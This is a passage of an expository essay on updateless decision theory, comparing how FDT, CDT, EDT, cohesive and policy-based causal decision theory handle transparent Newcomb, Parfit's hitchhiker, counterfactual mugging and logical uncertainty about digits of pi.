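FDT differs from CDT in using logical dependence and in being updateless. MacDermott and colleagues credit this verdict to updatelessness, because updateless CDT gives the same verdict. The predictor examines the agent, forms an expectation about how she would respond to a full box, and fills the box or leaves it empty. Each step is ordinary cause and effect. An agent who intervenes on her policy in a causal model therefore changes the probability that box B is full, and the expected payoffs are those in the table. The causal and logical-causal models of the problem have the same arrows, so it doesn't matter which the agent uses.

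Greene reaches a similar conclusion from a pair of experiments like those described earlier for ordinary Newcomb, except that the second varies people's decision theory instead of their policy. Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that a one-boxer can accept the causal theorist's notion of expected utility and disagree only about whether to vary acts or decision theories.

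All this assumes that the policy comes before the prediction. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Suppose she bases it on the genes that will later shape the agent's policy. The policy and the prediction then have a common cause, as the twins' policies do in a causal model, so intervening on the policy leaves the probability of a full box at some fixed p. Taking both boxes when box B is full adds p × $1,000 to the expected payoff, so an updateless CDT agent takes both. An updateless EDT agent still takes one, because a one-boxing policy is evidence of one-boxing genes. In most tellings of the story, though, the policy causes the prediction, so the one-boxing verdict doesn't require logical dependence.

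Updatelessness may also be unnecessary for taking one box. In the table of verdicts from MacDermott and colleagues, updateful FDT takes both boxes. But according to Arbital, timeless decision theory takes one even without being updateless. Its agent accepts that box B is full, then considers what would have happened if her algorithm had returned "take both" in response to a full box. Box B would have been empty, because the predictor was forecasting what that algorithm returns.

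The two verdicts come from different calculations. In the formula for updateful FDT, the agent conditions on the observation while she evaluates the act, so the box is full in every scenario she considers. Arbital's agent uses the observation to form her beliefs but lets the supposition about her algorithm override it. Her reasoning is therefore on the top rung of Pearl's hierarchy, which concerns what would have happened had things gone differently. More precisely, then, an agent takes both boxes because she holds fixed what she has seen while she compares her options.

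The second calculation is also less dependable than comparing policies in advance. If the agent is already sure that she takes both boxes, she has to interpret a full box as a sign that the predictor misjudged her. Suppose she holds that mistake fixed and imagines that she had been a one-boxer. The predictor would then have taken her for a two-boxer and left box B empty, so she concludes that she is better off taking both. Arbital itself notes that updateful timeless decision theory happens to get the highest score here but does not do so on problems of this kind in general.

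### What the predictor has to predict

Many statements of the problem leave out the clause about seeing a full box. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, for example, the predictor simply forecasts which boxes the contestant will take. The left of two transparent boxes is empty if the predictor expected the contestant to take both, and full if it expected the contestant to take only the left one.

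With that wording, some agents make accurate prediction impossible. Consider an agent who takes one box if box B is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor expects her to take one box, box B is full, and she takes both. If the predictor expects her to take both, box B is empty, and she takes one. The predictor is wrong every time, no matter how well it understands her. This can't happen in ordinary Newcomb, because the agent doesn't see the contents and so can't use them to do the opposite of what was predicted.

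An agent who takes one box only if box B is full causes the opposite problem. Either prediction about her would come true, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor should make.

In his statement of Gibbard and Harper's case, Meacham handles both kinds of agent by stipulation. Agents whose dispositions make correct prediction impossible may not play. If an agent would make either prediction come true, the predictor leaves the box empty. CDT and EDT agents can still play, which is all Gibbard and Harper needed to show that both end up poor. In Drescher's version, which both MacDermott and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, the predictor instead forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a full box. Every agent has some response to a full box, so every agent can play.

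These two repairs produce different problems, as the expected payoffs at 99% accuracy show.

| Policy | Prediction of the response to a full box | Prediction of the act, with Meacham's stipulations |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take one | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one only if box B is full | $990,010 | $1,000 |
| Take one only if box B is empty | $10,010 | not allowed to play |

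The best policy in Drescher's version earns only $1,000 in Meacham's, where the best policy is to take one box no matter what. An updateless agent in Meacham's version who has the bad luck to find box B empty will therefore take the empty box and leave the $1,000 behind. Critics of updatelessness could reasonably find this harder to accept than leaving $1,000 behind to take a million. An updateless agent doesn't do this in Drescher's version, so the objection applies to one-boxing in only some forms of the problem.

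MacDermott and colleagues use a causal graph to explain why conditional prediction works. If the agent sees the prediction before acting, the graph has an arrow from the prediction to the decision. If the prediction also depends on the decision, a second arrow runs back and creates a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. A similar problem arises if someone claims only a correlation, such as that box B is full in 99% of the cases where agents take one box and empty in 99% of the cases where they take both. A population of agents who take one box only when box B is empty would make that claim false.

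They propose that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's policy and not on her act. The dependence may be causal, logical or evidential. The policy is settled before the agent sees anything, so the dependence runs from policy to prediction to decision, without a loop. Predicting the response to a full box is a special case, because that response is one part of the policy. The principle also shows that the outright wording is incomplete, because its author has to say what the predictor does with each of the four policies, and for one of them no forecast of the act can be correct. The problem would still be well defined if the predictor left the box empty for agents with that policy, but she would not be accurate about them.

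Another problem with conditional prediction is that nobody can check all of it. An agent who finds box B empty never shows what she would have done had it been full. In Arbital's account, everyone who has seen a full box so far has taken only that box, while some of those who saw an empty one have indignantly insisted that they would have done the same. Only the first group's choices test the predictor. If an agent is a program, the predictor or an auditor can test it by running it on the input "box B is full". There may be no such test for a human's claim that she would have taken one box.

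An agent's response can also depend on things outside her. Arbital describes a trick, credited to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, in which the agent decides to wait until evening and take one box only if the S&P 500 has risen that day. If she then sees a full box, she has a reliable forecast of the stock market, which may be worth more to her than the million. Under this policy, her choice depends on both the box and the index, so the predictor can foresee her response to a full box only by foreseeing the index as well. The standard problem tacitly assumes that the agent's response depends only on the contents of the boxes.

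### The same payoffs in the desert

Yudkowsky and Soares call paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker "precisely equivalent" to taking one box in transparent Newcomb. The payoffs support this, since the benefit of the lift to the city corresponds to that of the full box.

| | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the benefit, gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Gets the benefit, keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
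| Doesn't get the benefit | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Each figure in the first column is $1,001,000 more than the figure beside it. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option has the higher expected utility, so an agent has the same reasons in both problems. The expected values also differ by $1,001,000. If the traveller's policy is to pay, her expected loss is $10,990, which corresponds to the expected $990,010 from taking one box only if box B is full. If her policy is not to pay, her expected loss is $990,000, which corresponds to the expected $11,000 from always taking both boxes.

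The bottom row assumes that the Newcomb agent takes both boxes when box B is empty. A traveller left in the desert keeps her $1,000 without making a decision, so two of the four Newcomb policies have no counterpart in her case. For the same reason, the hitchhiker problem never needed repair. The driver can only be predicting what the traveller would do in the city, and a traveller who never gets there cannot prove the driver wrong.

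Intuitions about the two problems nonetheless differ. Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people think the rational traveller pays, whereas the most common view of transparent Newcomb is that the rational agent takes both boxes. According to Greene, the philosopher Frank Arntzenius calls people who take one box there "insane". Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that transparent Newcomb brings to mind money left behind in a box, while the traveller's story brings to mind death in the desert, and that refusing to pay seems wrong because the traveller would be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust and recommend one-boxing on other grounds.

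But the moral explanation helps two-boxers at least as much. The dollar figures are supposed to stand for everything the agent cares about. If the traveller would feel worse about breaking her word than about losing $1,000, then paying is better for her even once she is in the city, and CDT and EDT agents would pay too. Someone who thinks she should pay may be imagining a traveller with a conscience. The case tests updatelessness only if the traveller cares about neither the driver nor the promise, and it is much less obvious that such a person would be irrational to keep the money.

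Two-boxers also reject the comparison of winnings. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that who ends up richer matters only if everyone faces the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT. In transparent Newcomb, the agents visibly face different choices. One-boxers mostly choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $1,000.

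Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that the dinner is a fair comparison. They accept that it is unfair to reward or punish agents for how they decide, but think it is fair to do so for what they are predicted to do. Schwarz's host serves the menus according to the theory a guest has endorsed, whatever the guest orders. Drescher's predictor ignores which theory an agent holds, so a CDT agent would find box B full if she could be relied on to take only that box. From the updateless standpoint, the choice an agent faces is itself a result of her policy. An updateful agent who sees a full box replies that this is the only choice she faces. If she takes both boxes, she is right that she gets $1,000 more than by taking one, but only about one in a hundred agents like her will ever see a full box.

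## What does counterfactual mugging show that transparent Newcomb does not?

In transparent Newcomb, agents who follow the updateless policy usually leave with a million dollars. Someone can like that result without accepting that an agent should care about possibilities she has ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who pays knows she will get nothing in return.

### The problem

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov imagines Omega, a completely honest predictor that can work out what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Omega tells the agent that a fair coin it tossed landed tails, so it is asking her for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She had no warning of the game, so she could not have committed in advance to paying, and she will never meet Omega again.

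| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing. As in transparent Newcomb, the predictor needn't be very good, since paying is the better policy before the toss as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. If Omega is infallible, the policy of paying is better whenever the chance of heads is above 1 in 101.

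Nesov also stipulates that, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the coin lands the same way in nearly all worlds. With a quantum coin toss, which would produce some worlds with heads and some with tails, a payer could tell herself that another version of her collects the $10,000.

### Why the payer gets nothing back

If the predictor in Drescher's version of transparent Newcomb is infallible, everyone who would take only the large box on seeing it full ends up richer than everyone who would take both. In counterfactual mugging, paying is a gamble even if Omega is infallible, and an agent who hears Omega's request already knows that she has lost the gamble.

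*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a forum post, calls problems like the mugging "mixed-upside" because the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. In an "all-upside" problem, an agent who reasons from the earlier standpoint does better in the situation she is actually in. A commenter adds that in the all-upside case, acting differently can make the agent's present situation impossible, whereas the mugged agent exists whatever she does. Transparent Newcomb with an infallible predictor is all-upside by this test, since nobody who would take both boxes ever sees both full.

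One-boxers therefore can't use their favourite argument, that agents who choose as they do end up richer. Among the agents whom Omega asks for money, those who refuse end up $100 richer than those who pay. Payers do better only if we also count the agents who saw heads, and the dispute is about whether those agents' winnings should matter to someone who saw tails.

Counterfactual mugging is a clean test of updatelessness only if the agent is certain that the coin really landed tails. If Omega predicts her choice by running a conscious simulation of her hearing its request, she may wonder whether she is that simulation. If she is, her paying would win $10,000 for the original, so even an updateful agent would have a reason to pay.

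### Why logical dependence is not enough

As Demski pointed out in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, counterfactual mugging separates an agent who judges policies with her present knowledge from one who judges them without it. Both compare the same policies, and they may agree about what depends on each policy. The first values paying at −$100 because she gives heads a probability of zero, while the second gives it a probability of one half and values paying at $4,950.

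Transparent Newcomb separates the two disagreements less cleanly, because the agent's policy affects what is in the box. Arbital's timeless agent can therefore update on seeing a full box and still take only that one, because it would have been empty if her algorithm had returned "take both". She can't reason this way about the coin in counterfactual mugging, because it would have landed tails whatever her algorithm returned.

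Timeless decision theory therefore recommends refusing, even though it uses logical dependence. An agent who follows it first updates on the coin having landed tails. She then supposes that her algorithm returns "pay" when Omega asks for $100. If Omega predicts her by working through the same algorithm, its prediction changes too. But the prediction affects her money only if the coin landed heads, which she now regards as impossible, so she counts only the $100 she would lose by paying.

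In his notes to the exchange, Bensinger gives this kind of failure as the reason UDT and FDT superseded timeless decision theory. Demski agreed that an updateless version of FDT would pay, and thought the difference was entirely due to updatelessness. As in transparent Newcomb, causal dependence is enough for an updateless agent if her policy causes the prediction.

### Should she pay?

Nesov left open whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning. One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega apologised, explaining that it would have given the agent $10,000 but had predicted she would refuse to pay on tails. The commenter argued that she would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and that anyone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when Omega asks.

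Someone who refuses to pay can reply that the disposition to pay is worth having but that paying is still irrational. Conciliatory causal theorists say the same about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Another commenter compared the mugging to a lottery with only two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, a friend buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Most people would probably pay him, but the case differs from the mugging in two ways. You have a continuing friendship with him and want him to do such favours again, while the agent has no such relationship with Omega. Your friend also presumably would have given you the winnings whether or not you would have covered a loss, while Omega's prize depends on the agent's willingness to pay.

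A symmetric version of the problem makes a stronger case for paying. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent pays on both sides and gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who refuses on both gets nothing. But the symmetry also gives some updateful agents a reason to pay. If an agent is sure that she responds to heads and tails in the same way, her paying now is evidence that she would have paid on the other side too. The original problem also offers no certain gain, so a person could pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the original.

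Another argument for paying is based on self-modification. Before the toss, an agent who expects to meet Omega tomorrow would accept an offer to become an agent who pays. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* concludes that theories recommending refusal are not worth studying, because an AI would soon abandon them. This may be a fair prediction about AIs that can rewrite themselves and foresee such problems. It doesn't follow that refusing is irrational for an agent who had no chance to self-modify beforehand, and Nesov's agent never formed a plan that refusing would break.

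In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the demand for consistency over time altogether. He takes the idea of time-slice rationality from Hedden (2015). On this view, a person's earlier and later selves are no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. If so, the mugged agent has no more duty to carry out her earlier self's preferred policy than to carry out a stranger's.

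The case for paying also depends on the choice of prior. Commenters on Nesov's post proposed No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet one of the two without yet knowing which. With Nesov's amounts, paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or 31%, by treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) Others replied that the agent can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared. But ignoring No-mega at that point is an update, and an updateless agent needs some reason to make it while refusing to update on the coin. Demski accepted in 2021 that UDT faces a basic question about which prior to use. This question is part of a broader dispute about acting on priors.

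Paying looks even worse when the request is repeated. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) gives an example in which Omega comes back a week later and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of one half, so the same calculation favours paying again. After a year of weekly visits, the agent has paid $5,200 over a single toss whose result she has known from the start. An updateless agent can reply that the same policy would have earned her $520,000 on heads. That reply is consistent, but I doubt that many people who would pay once would keep paying for a year.

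### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the digit is 8 and asks her for $100 because it is even. Had it been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000 if and only if she would have paid on learning that it was even. To someone who doesn't know the digit, odd and even seem equally likely, so the policy of paying appears to be worth $4,950, as it did with the coin.

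It is hard to specify what Omega is predicting. The next digit is 5. If Omega uses that one, it must work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, which it cannot be. Suppose the agent is a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs the program, it will calculate 5 and pay, so Omega will reward it, even though the program would never pay on an even digit. To prevent this, Nesov has Omega change the program's code so that the test "is the digit odd?" returns "no". The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent gets nothing.

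A commenter asks what Omega would do if the question were whether 0 is odd. So much of an agent's reasoning depends on such facts that there may be no clear place to intervene, and the result would depend on how Omega's program happened to work. With a coin, there is an objective answer to what the agent would do on tails, because Omega can run her program on the input "tails". Omega can also run it on the sentence "the digit is even", but then it predicts how she would respond to being told this, and she might check the claim and find it false. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) attempts to define the logical interventions that such suppositions seem to require.

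### Ignoring what one could have worked out

Even if Omega's question has a clear answer, an agent who pays must set aside a different kind of knowledge when the bet depends on a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. An agent can know everything about her own beliefs and about mathematics and still be unsure how a coin will land, but the digit follows from axioms she already accepts. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a prior that gives one half to "the digit is odd" must describe an agent who hasn't worked out everything that follows from her axioms.

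*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) shows why an agent might nevertheless want to keep such a prior. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the digit, but must write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega, and any money it wins or loses will be the AI's. For the AI, having the successor pay is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so it writes a successor that pays. But the successor may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, in which case it pays for the sake of a world it knows is contradictory.

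Forbidding the successor to calculate the digit would be a bad solution, because it might be offered an ordinary bet on the digit, where knowing the answer is useful. The successor needs a "logical prior", which keeps some weight on mathematical possibilities that later turn out to be impossible. According to *Open problem*, a forum post, such a prior would have to be computable, give sensible answers about what would follow from different choices, and incorporate only a fixed set of logical facts.

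*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes three attempts to build a logical prior, mostly by the post's author and Paul Christiano. The first added axioms to a theory one at a time, choosing at random between each axiom and its negation while avoiding contradictions that had short proofs. This could get stuck if both choices led to such a contradiction. The second scored theories by how many consistency checks they passed, but the resulting definition of "if A, then B" allowed the axioms of arithmetic to imply both their own consistency and their own inconsistency.

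Their third attempt randomly samples valid proofs, favouring short ones, from several theories that may be inconsistent. One theory might add to arithmetic the claim that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another the claim that it is odd. To evaluate a program, the agent looks at sampled proofs that begin by supposing it runs that program and end with an amount of utility. It uses the share of these proofs ending in each amount as that amount's probability. Since the agent chooses a program to run instead of an immediate answer, it can choose one that calculates the digit for a straight bet and pays in the mugging. The author thought this solved the original problem but was unsure whether it was the right general approach.

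*Logical Induction* (2016) gave a broader account of reasonable belief about unproved mathematics. Roughly, it requires that no betting strategy that an efficient algorithm could construct can exploit a reasoner's beliefs. A logical inductor, an algorithm that meets this standard, can have sensible credences about a digit before calculating it. But its guarantees apply only in the long run, and because it keeps learning, it eventually becomes confident of the digit. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski therefore has an early stage of a logical inductor choose the policy that later stages follow.

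This makes the agent only partly updateless, and somebody must decide how early the inductor should choose its policy. It needs to know enough to choose a sensible one, but if it already knows the digit, it won't pay. *Two Types of Updatelessness* gives the example of a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. The agent could ignore the final answer but use the fact that large primes are rare, or that the number doesn't end in 5. Each fact changes the odds, and there is no obvious point at which to stop using them.

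It isn't even clear that she can recognise a fair logical coin. A commenter on that post models an agent that can search only for short proofs, when settling the coin takes a long one. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't prove that Omega won't find a much shorter proof of the coin's value. It could instead judge from experience that the problem is hard, as people do with codes that nobody has broken. How Omega chooses its questions also matters. If it deliberately makes the prize depend on complicated falsehoods, an agent that pays because each one seems like a coin toss will lose every time.

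### Trusting a cleverer successor

With an ordinary coin, the agent who chooses the policy can reason as well as the one who carries it out. She can write down "pay on tails", and her later self only has to see how the coin lands. When a mathematical fact replaces the coin, the later self is better at reasoning. The earlier agent can't list every theorem her later self might prove and choose a response to each, so she has to hand control to a program she doesn't fully understand. For this reason, a 2017 post by Garrabrant, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites, classifies logical updatelessness as a problem of robust delegation.

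An agent can learn the digit and still act as her earlier self would have wanted. But before making the discoveries that would help her decide well, the earlier self must decide which later acts may depend on which discoveries. If she lets an act depend on more of what she learns, she can respond better to the world as it is, but she gives up more of the gains from committing in advance. Waiting to decide until she has learned everything doesn't avoid this trade-off, because the decision would then depend on everything she had learned.

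Some later work looks for conditions under which the delegation succeeds. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results on when agents preserve their properties over time, for several versions of updateless decision theory. They study agents that maximise expected utility, whereas earlier work focused on agents that must prove their successors safe, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a system can trust its own proofs. Vanessa Kosoy claimed on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism, her approach to reasoning when the truth may lie outside all of an agent's hypotheses, handles both counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem. Her claim covers the version with an ordinary coin, but does not by itself settle how much arithmetic an agent should ignore.

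A more modest option is to be updateless about observations but updateful about calculations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi. She never has to act on arithmetic she knows to be false, but if she can't yet calculate the digit, she would still prefer to build a successor that pays. She also needs a way to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart, which is hard when she reads the digit off a calculator.

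## What do updateless causal and cohesive decision theory recommend?

An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging does what she would have committed herself to do if she had had the chance. Some philosophers think that standard decision theory gives good advice and that agents who cannot commit themselves are merely unlucky. Meacham disagrees, and to argue his case he develops cohesive decision theory, an updateless theory that does not mention algorithms or source code.

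### The Binding Principle

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory in this way in 2004. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave Eden, a loss of 10. Eve regards her choices as independent. One more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so taking it is always a gain. Under both CDT and EDT she takes every piece and ends up with −9, when she could have had almost 1 by stopping after a hundred.

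If Eve could bind herself to a finite number of pieces, both theories would permit her to do so. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne therefore blame her inability to bind herself, not the theories. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a theory. Binding here means having an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan. Willpower is different, because an EDT agent with an iron will still makes only plans that accord with EDT, so her will doesn't lead her to any new outcomes.

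Meacham rejects the principle because he thinks it replaces the problem with a different one, as an older defence of CDT does. In that case, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death, who is very good at predicting where people will be, has already written down the city where she will meet him. Under CDT, any reason to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa, so he regrets either choice as soon as he makes it. Some defenders reply that the difficulty tends to disappear if he can decide by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. But a man with such a coin has a 50% chance of surviving, while the man in the story has almost none. They face different problems, and good advice for one doesn't excuse bad advice for the other. The same is true of Eve with and without the power to bind herself. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody would excuse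 a theory's bad results because omniscient agents avoid them.

Meacham is inclined to accept a weaker principle, that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against one rule in particular if no rule could avoid that result without binding. This principle protects CDT and EDT only if every other rule also leads Eve to disaster, and Meacham offers cohesive decision theory as a rule that avoids it.

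### Cohesive expected utility

A comprehensive strategy is a policy for every decision problem that an agent could face. Meacham counts her current credences, utilities and options as part of the problem, so what she has learned affects what the strategy prescribes but not which strategy is best. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. CS is the claim that she acts in accordance with the strategy, iu gives her initial utilities, and ic gives her initial credences. Meacham would prefer to understand these credences as the ones she ought to have with no evidence. She should do whatever the highest-scoring strategy prescribes for the problem she is in.

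The colon is a placeholder. If it stands for ordinary conditional probability, the rule is evidential and corresponds to updateless EDT. In the causal version, which corresponds to updateless CDT, she "images" her credences on CS. That is, she moves the probability of each world where she departs from the strategy to worlds where she follows it, while holding fixed what her following it would not affect.

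The correspondence is looser for the causal version. If supposing CS changed only her acts and their effects, a prediction based on her character would stay the same, and she would take both boxes in ordinary Newcomb. But Meacham also describes a cohesive agent as doing what she would have bound herself to do. On that description, the supposed changes have to start earlier, when binding herself could still have influenced the predictor. His list of his rules' counterintuitive results includes one-boxing in transparent Newcomb, but only for the evidential versions.

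The formula uses credences and utilities that the agent may no longer have, or even remember. Standard theories use only her current ones, so Meacham adds a formula that does the same:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : CS) × u(w)

Here cr and u are her current credences and utilities, and each icᵢ is one possibility for her initial credences. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging she thinks it equally likely that her initial credence in heads was 0.5 or 0.2. Paying is worth $4,950 if it was 0.5, and 0.2 × $10,000 − 0.8 × $100 = $1,920 if it was 0.2. The average is $3,435, so she pays. Her certainty that the coin landed tails matters only as evidence about her initial credences.

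Using an agent's current utilities instead of her initial ones makes a difference when her desires change. Meacham describes someone who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. After the change, her best strategy is to promote happiness for the rest of her life if we use her initial utilities, but to make money if we use her current ones.

### Doing without an earlier commitment

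Gauthier and McClennen's resolute agent, who drinks the toxin, must first have made a plan, as must the agent in Michael Bratman's similar theory. Meacham's rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent in counterfactual mugging had no warning, so she has no resolution to keep. She pays under the evidential rule because paying is part of the best strategy, even if she had not thought of it before.

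The lack of a plan causes trouble for Eve. One more piece is always slightly better, so no finite number is best, and Meacham allows her any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit. Whichever piece Satan offers, some permitted strategy includes taking it. The rule therefore lets Eve follow one strategy at the hundredth piece, a greedier one at the next, and so on until she has eaten the whole apple. Meacham claims only that his rule permits her to stop. If she had planned to take a hundred pieces and were resolute in Gauthier's or McClennen's sense, she would have to stop there.

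A cohesive agent also ignores her own weaknesses. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy, if she follows it, is to go and stay sober, so under his rule she should go. EDT recommends staying at home, because an EDT agent conditions on going and takes into account that she would probably drink there.

### Policy-based causal decision theory

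Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a philosophy thesis, comes to a similar theory from the causal side. Barnett agrees with CDT that only causal dependence matters, but thinks that an agent who decides what to do also decides what kind of agent to be. In policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), she has a causal graph with an arrow from a policy variable to her act. The value π(D, a) of that variable means "be the kind of agent that does a in decision problem D", and it makes her do a with probability 1. She chooses the act with the highest value of

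EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) × U(o)

where the sum runs over outcomes o. This is MacDermott and colleagues' formula for updateless CDT, written out in full. The agent also declines to condition on anything that happened between the time her policy came into being and the time she acts. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, where the agent may lose $5 or gain $1,000,000, paying is worth $499,997.50. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in that particular case, and accepts it because the same refusal to update gets Parfit's hitchhiker out of the desert.

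PCDT differs from cohesive decision theory in how much of a policy the agent varies. Cohesive decision theory's comprehensive strategies cover every problem, but Barnett treats two policies as the same if they prescribe the same act in the problem at hand. The difference matters when the agent may have made mistakes before. In Barnett's example, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to an agent, and anyone who registered an interest last year gets $100 off. She can't remember whether she registered. Signing up gains her $50 if she did and loses her $50 if she didn't, so she should sign up only if her credence that she registered is at least 0.5. PCDT gives this answer because her policy about signing up has no influence on whether she registered.

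The best comprehensive strategy is to register and then sign up. An agent who supposes that she follows this strategy throughout must suppose that she registered. Cohesive decision theory therefore seems to tell her to sign up even if p is 0.1 and she expects to lose $40. This is the same problem as the alcoholic's, except that the lapse is in the past rather than the future.

PCDT handles both cases well but seems to go wrong in Eve's case. If she varies only her response to the piece in front of her, eating one more piece is always a gain, so she eats the whole apple. To coordinate her acts over time, an agent has to vary her responses to several problems together, and she then has to assume something about whether she will follow, or has followed, the rest of the strategy.

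Barnett also objects to Meacham's use of initial credences. Greene observed that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem reason from an earlier point in time, not from a different body of evidence. Barnett therefore has the agent keep her current credences and vary her policy. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, since a PCDT agent also ignores what has happened since her policy came into being, though she keeps what she knows about earlier events. If Omega tossed its coin before anyone had designed her, she can apparently take tails as given and refuse to pay, whereas an updateless EDT agent whose prior reflects no evidence at all would still pay.

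Barnett thinks that PCDT is probably equivalent to Spohn's version of causal decision theory. Spohn draws a decision node that causes both the act and the prediction, then replaces that node with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow is shorthand for the common cause and does not represent backwards causation. Barnett finds PCDT easier to apply because each value of Spohn's decision node is a causal network, while each value of the policy variable is a plain statement about what the agent does. The two theories might still give different verdicts when the agent has made an observation after her policy came into being, since it is unclear how Spohn would treat such observations.

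An agent who chooses by policy may still need ways of committing herself. Barnett discusses a case of Parfit's in which an armed man threatens to shoot a woman's children unless she opens her safe. If she opens it, he may kill the whole family anyway, so that nobody can report his car. She has a drug that will make her temporarily insane and therefore immune to threats. If the man could read her policy, she would only need to be the kind of person who ignores threats and doesn't report the car. He can't read it, so she takes the drug. Once she recovers, she still doesn't report the car under PCDT, though she would under CDT.

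Meacham thinks a cohesive theory is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct prescriptions. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* defends a related view, derived from Gauthier, on different grounds. It holds that intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either that view or CDT, and favours the disposition-based view because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

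### When does a policy begin?

PCDT uses the same formula as the graphical version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein considered, except that their graphs also contain logical relations. They thought that a causal agent who chose among policies would still go wrong in a problem called retro blackmail. In this problem, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 each unless the AI pays him $100 to remove it, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the AI can modify itself so that it never pays. The researcher can work out from the original code whether it will do this.

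Under ordinary CDT, the AI takes the probability p of an attack as fixed. If it modifies itself, it expects to lose $150 × p. If it doesn't, it will pay when attacked and expects to lose $100 × p. It therefore doesn't modify itself, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argued that choosing a policy would not help, because the AI's choice doesn't causally affect the copy that the researcher is studying. Barnett replies that the AI's policy is its original source code, from which the researcher's copy descends. Intervening on the policy changes the copy, so a PCDT agent modifies itself and the researcher doesn't release the virus. Barnett attributes the disagreement to the time assigned to the policy variable in the graph.

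Barnett proposes that the variable stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI, this might be a file or pseudocode on a napkin, and for a human, some collection of neurons. In a deterministic universe, the initial state also determines the policy, but it doesn't implement the decision procedure, so the agent can't intervene on that state.

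This proposal limits how far back in time a PCDT agent can have influence. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes, the predictor may rely on a gene that predetermines the choice. A gene helps produce a decision procedure but doesn't implement one. If the predictor relied on the gene before the agent had any policy, a PCDT agent should apparently take both boxes, although Barnett expects her to take one.

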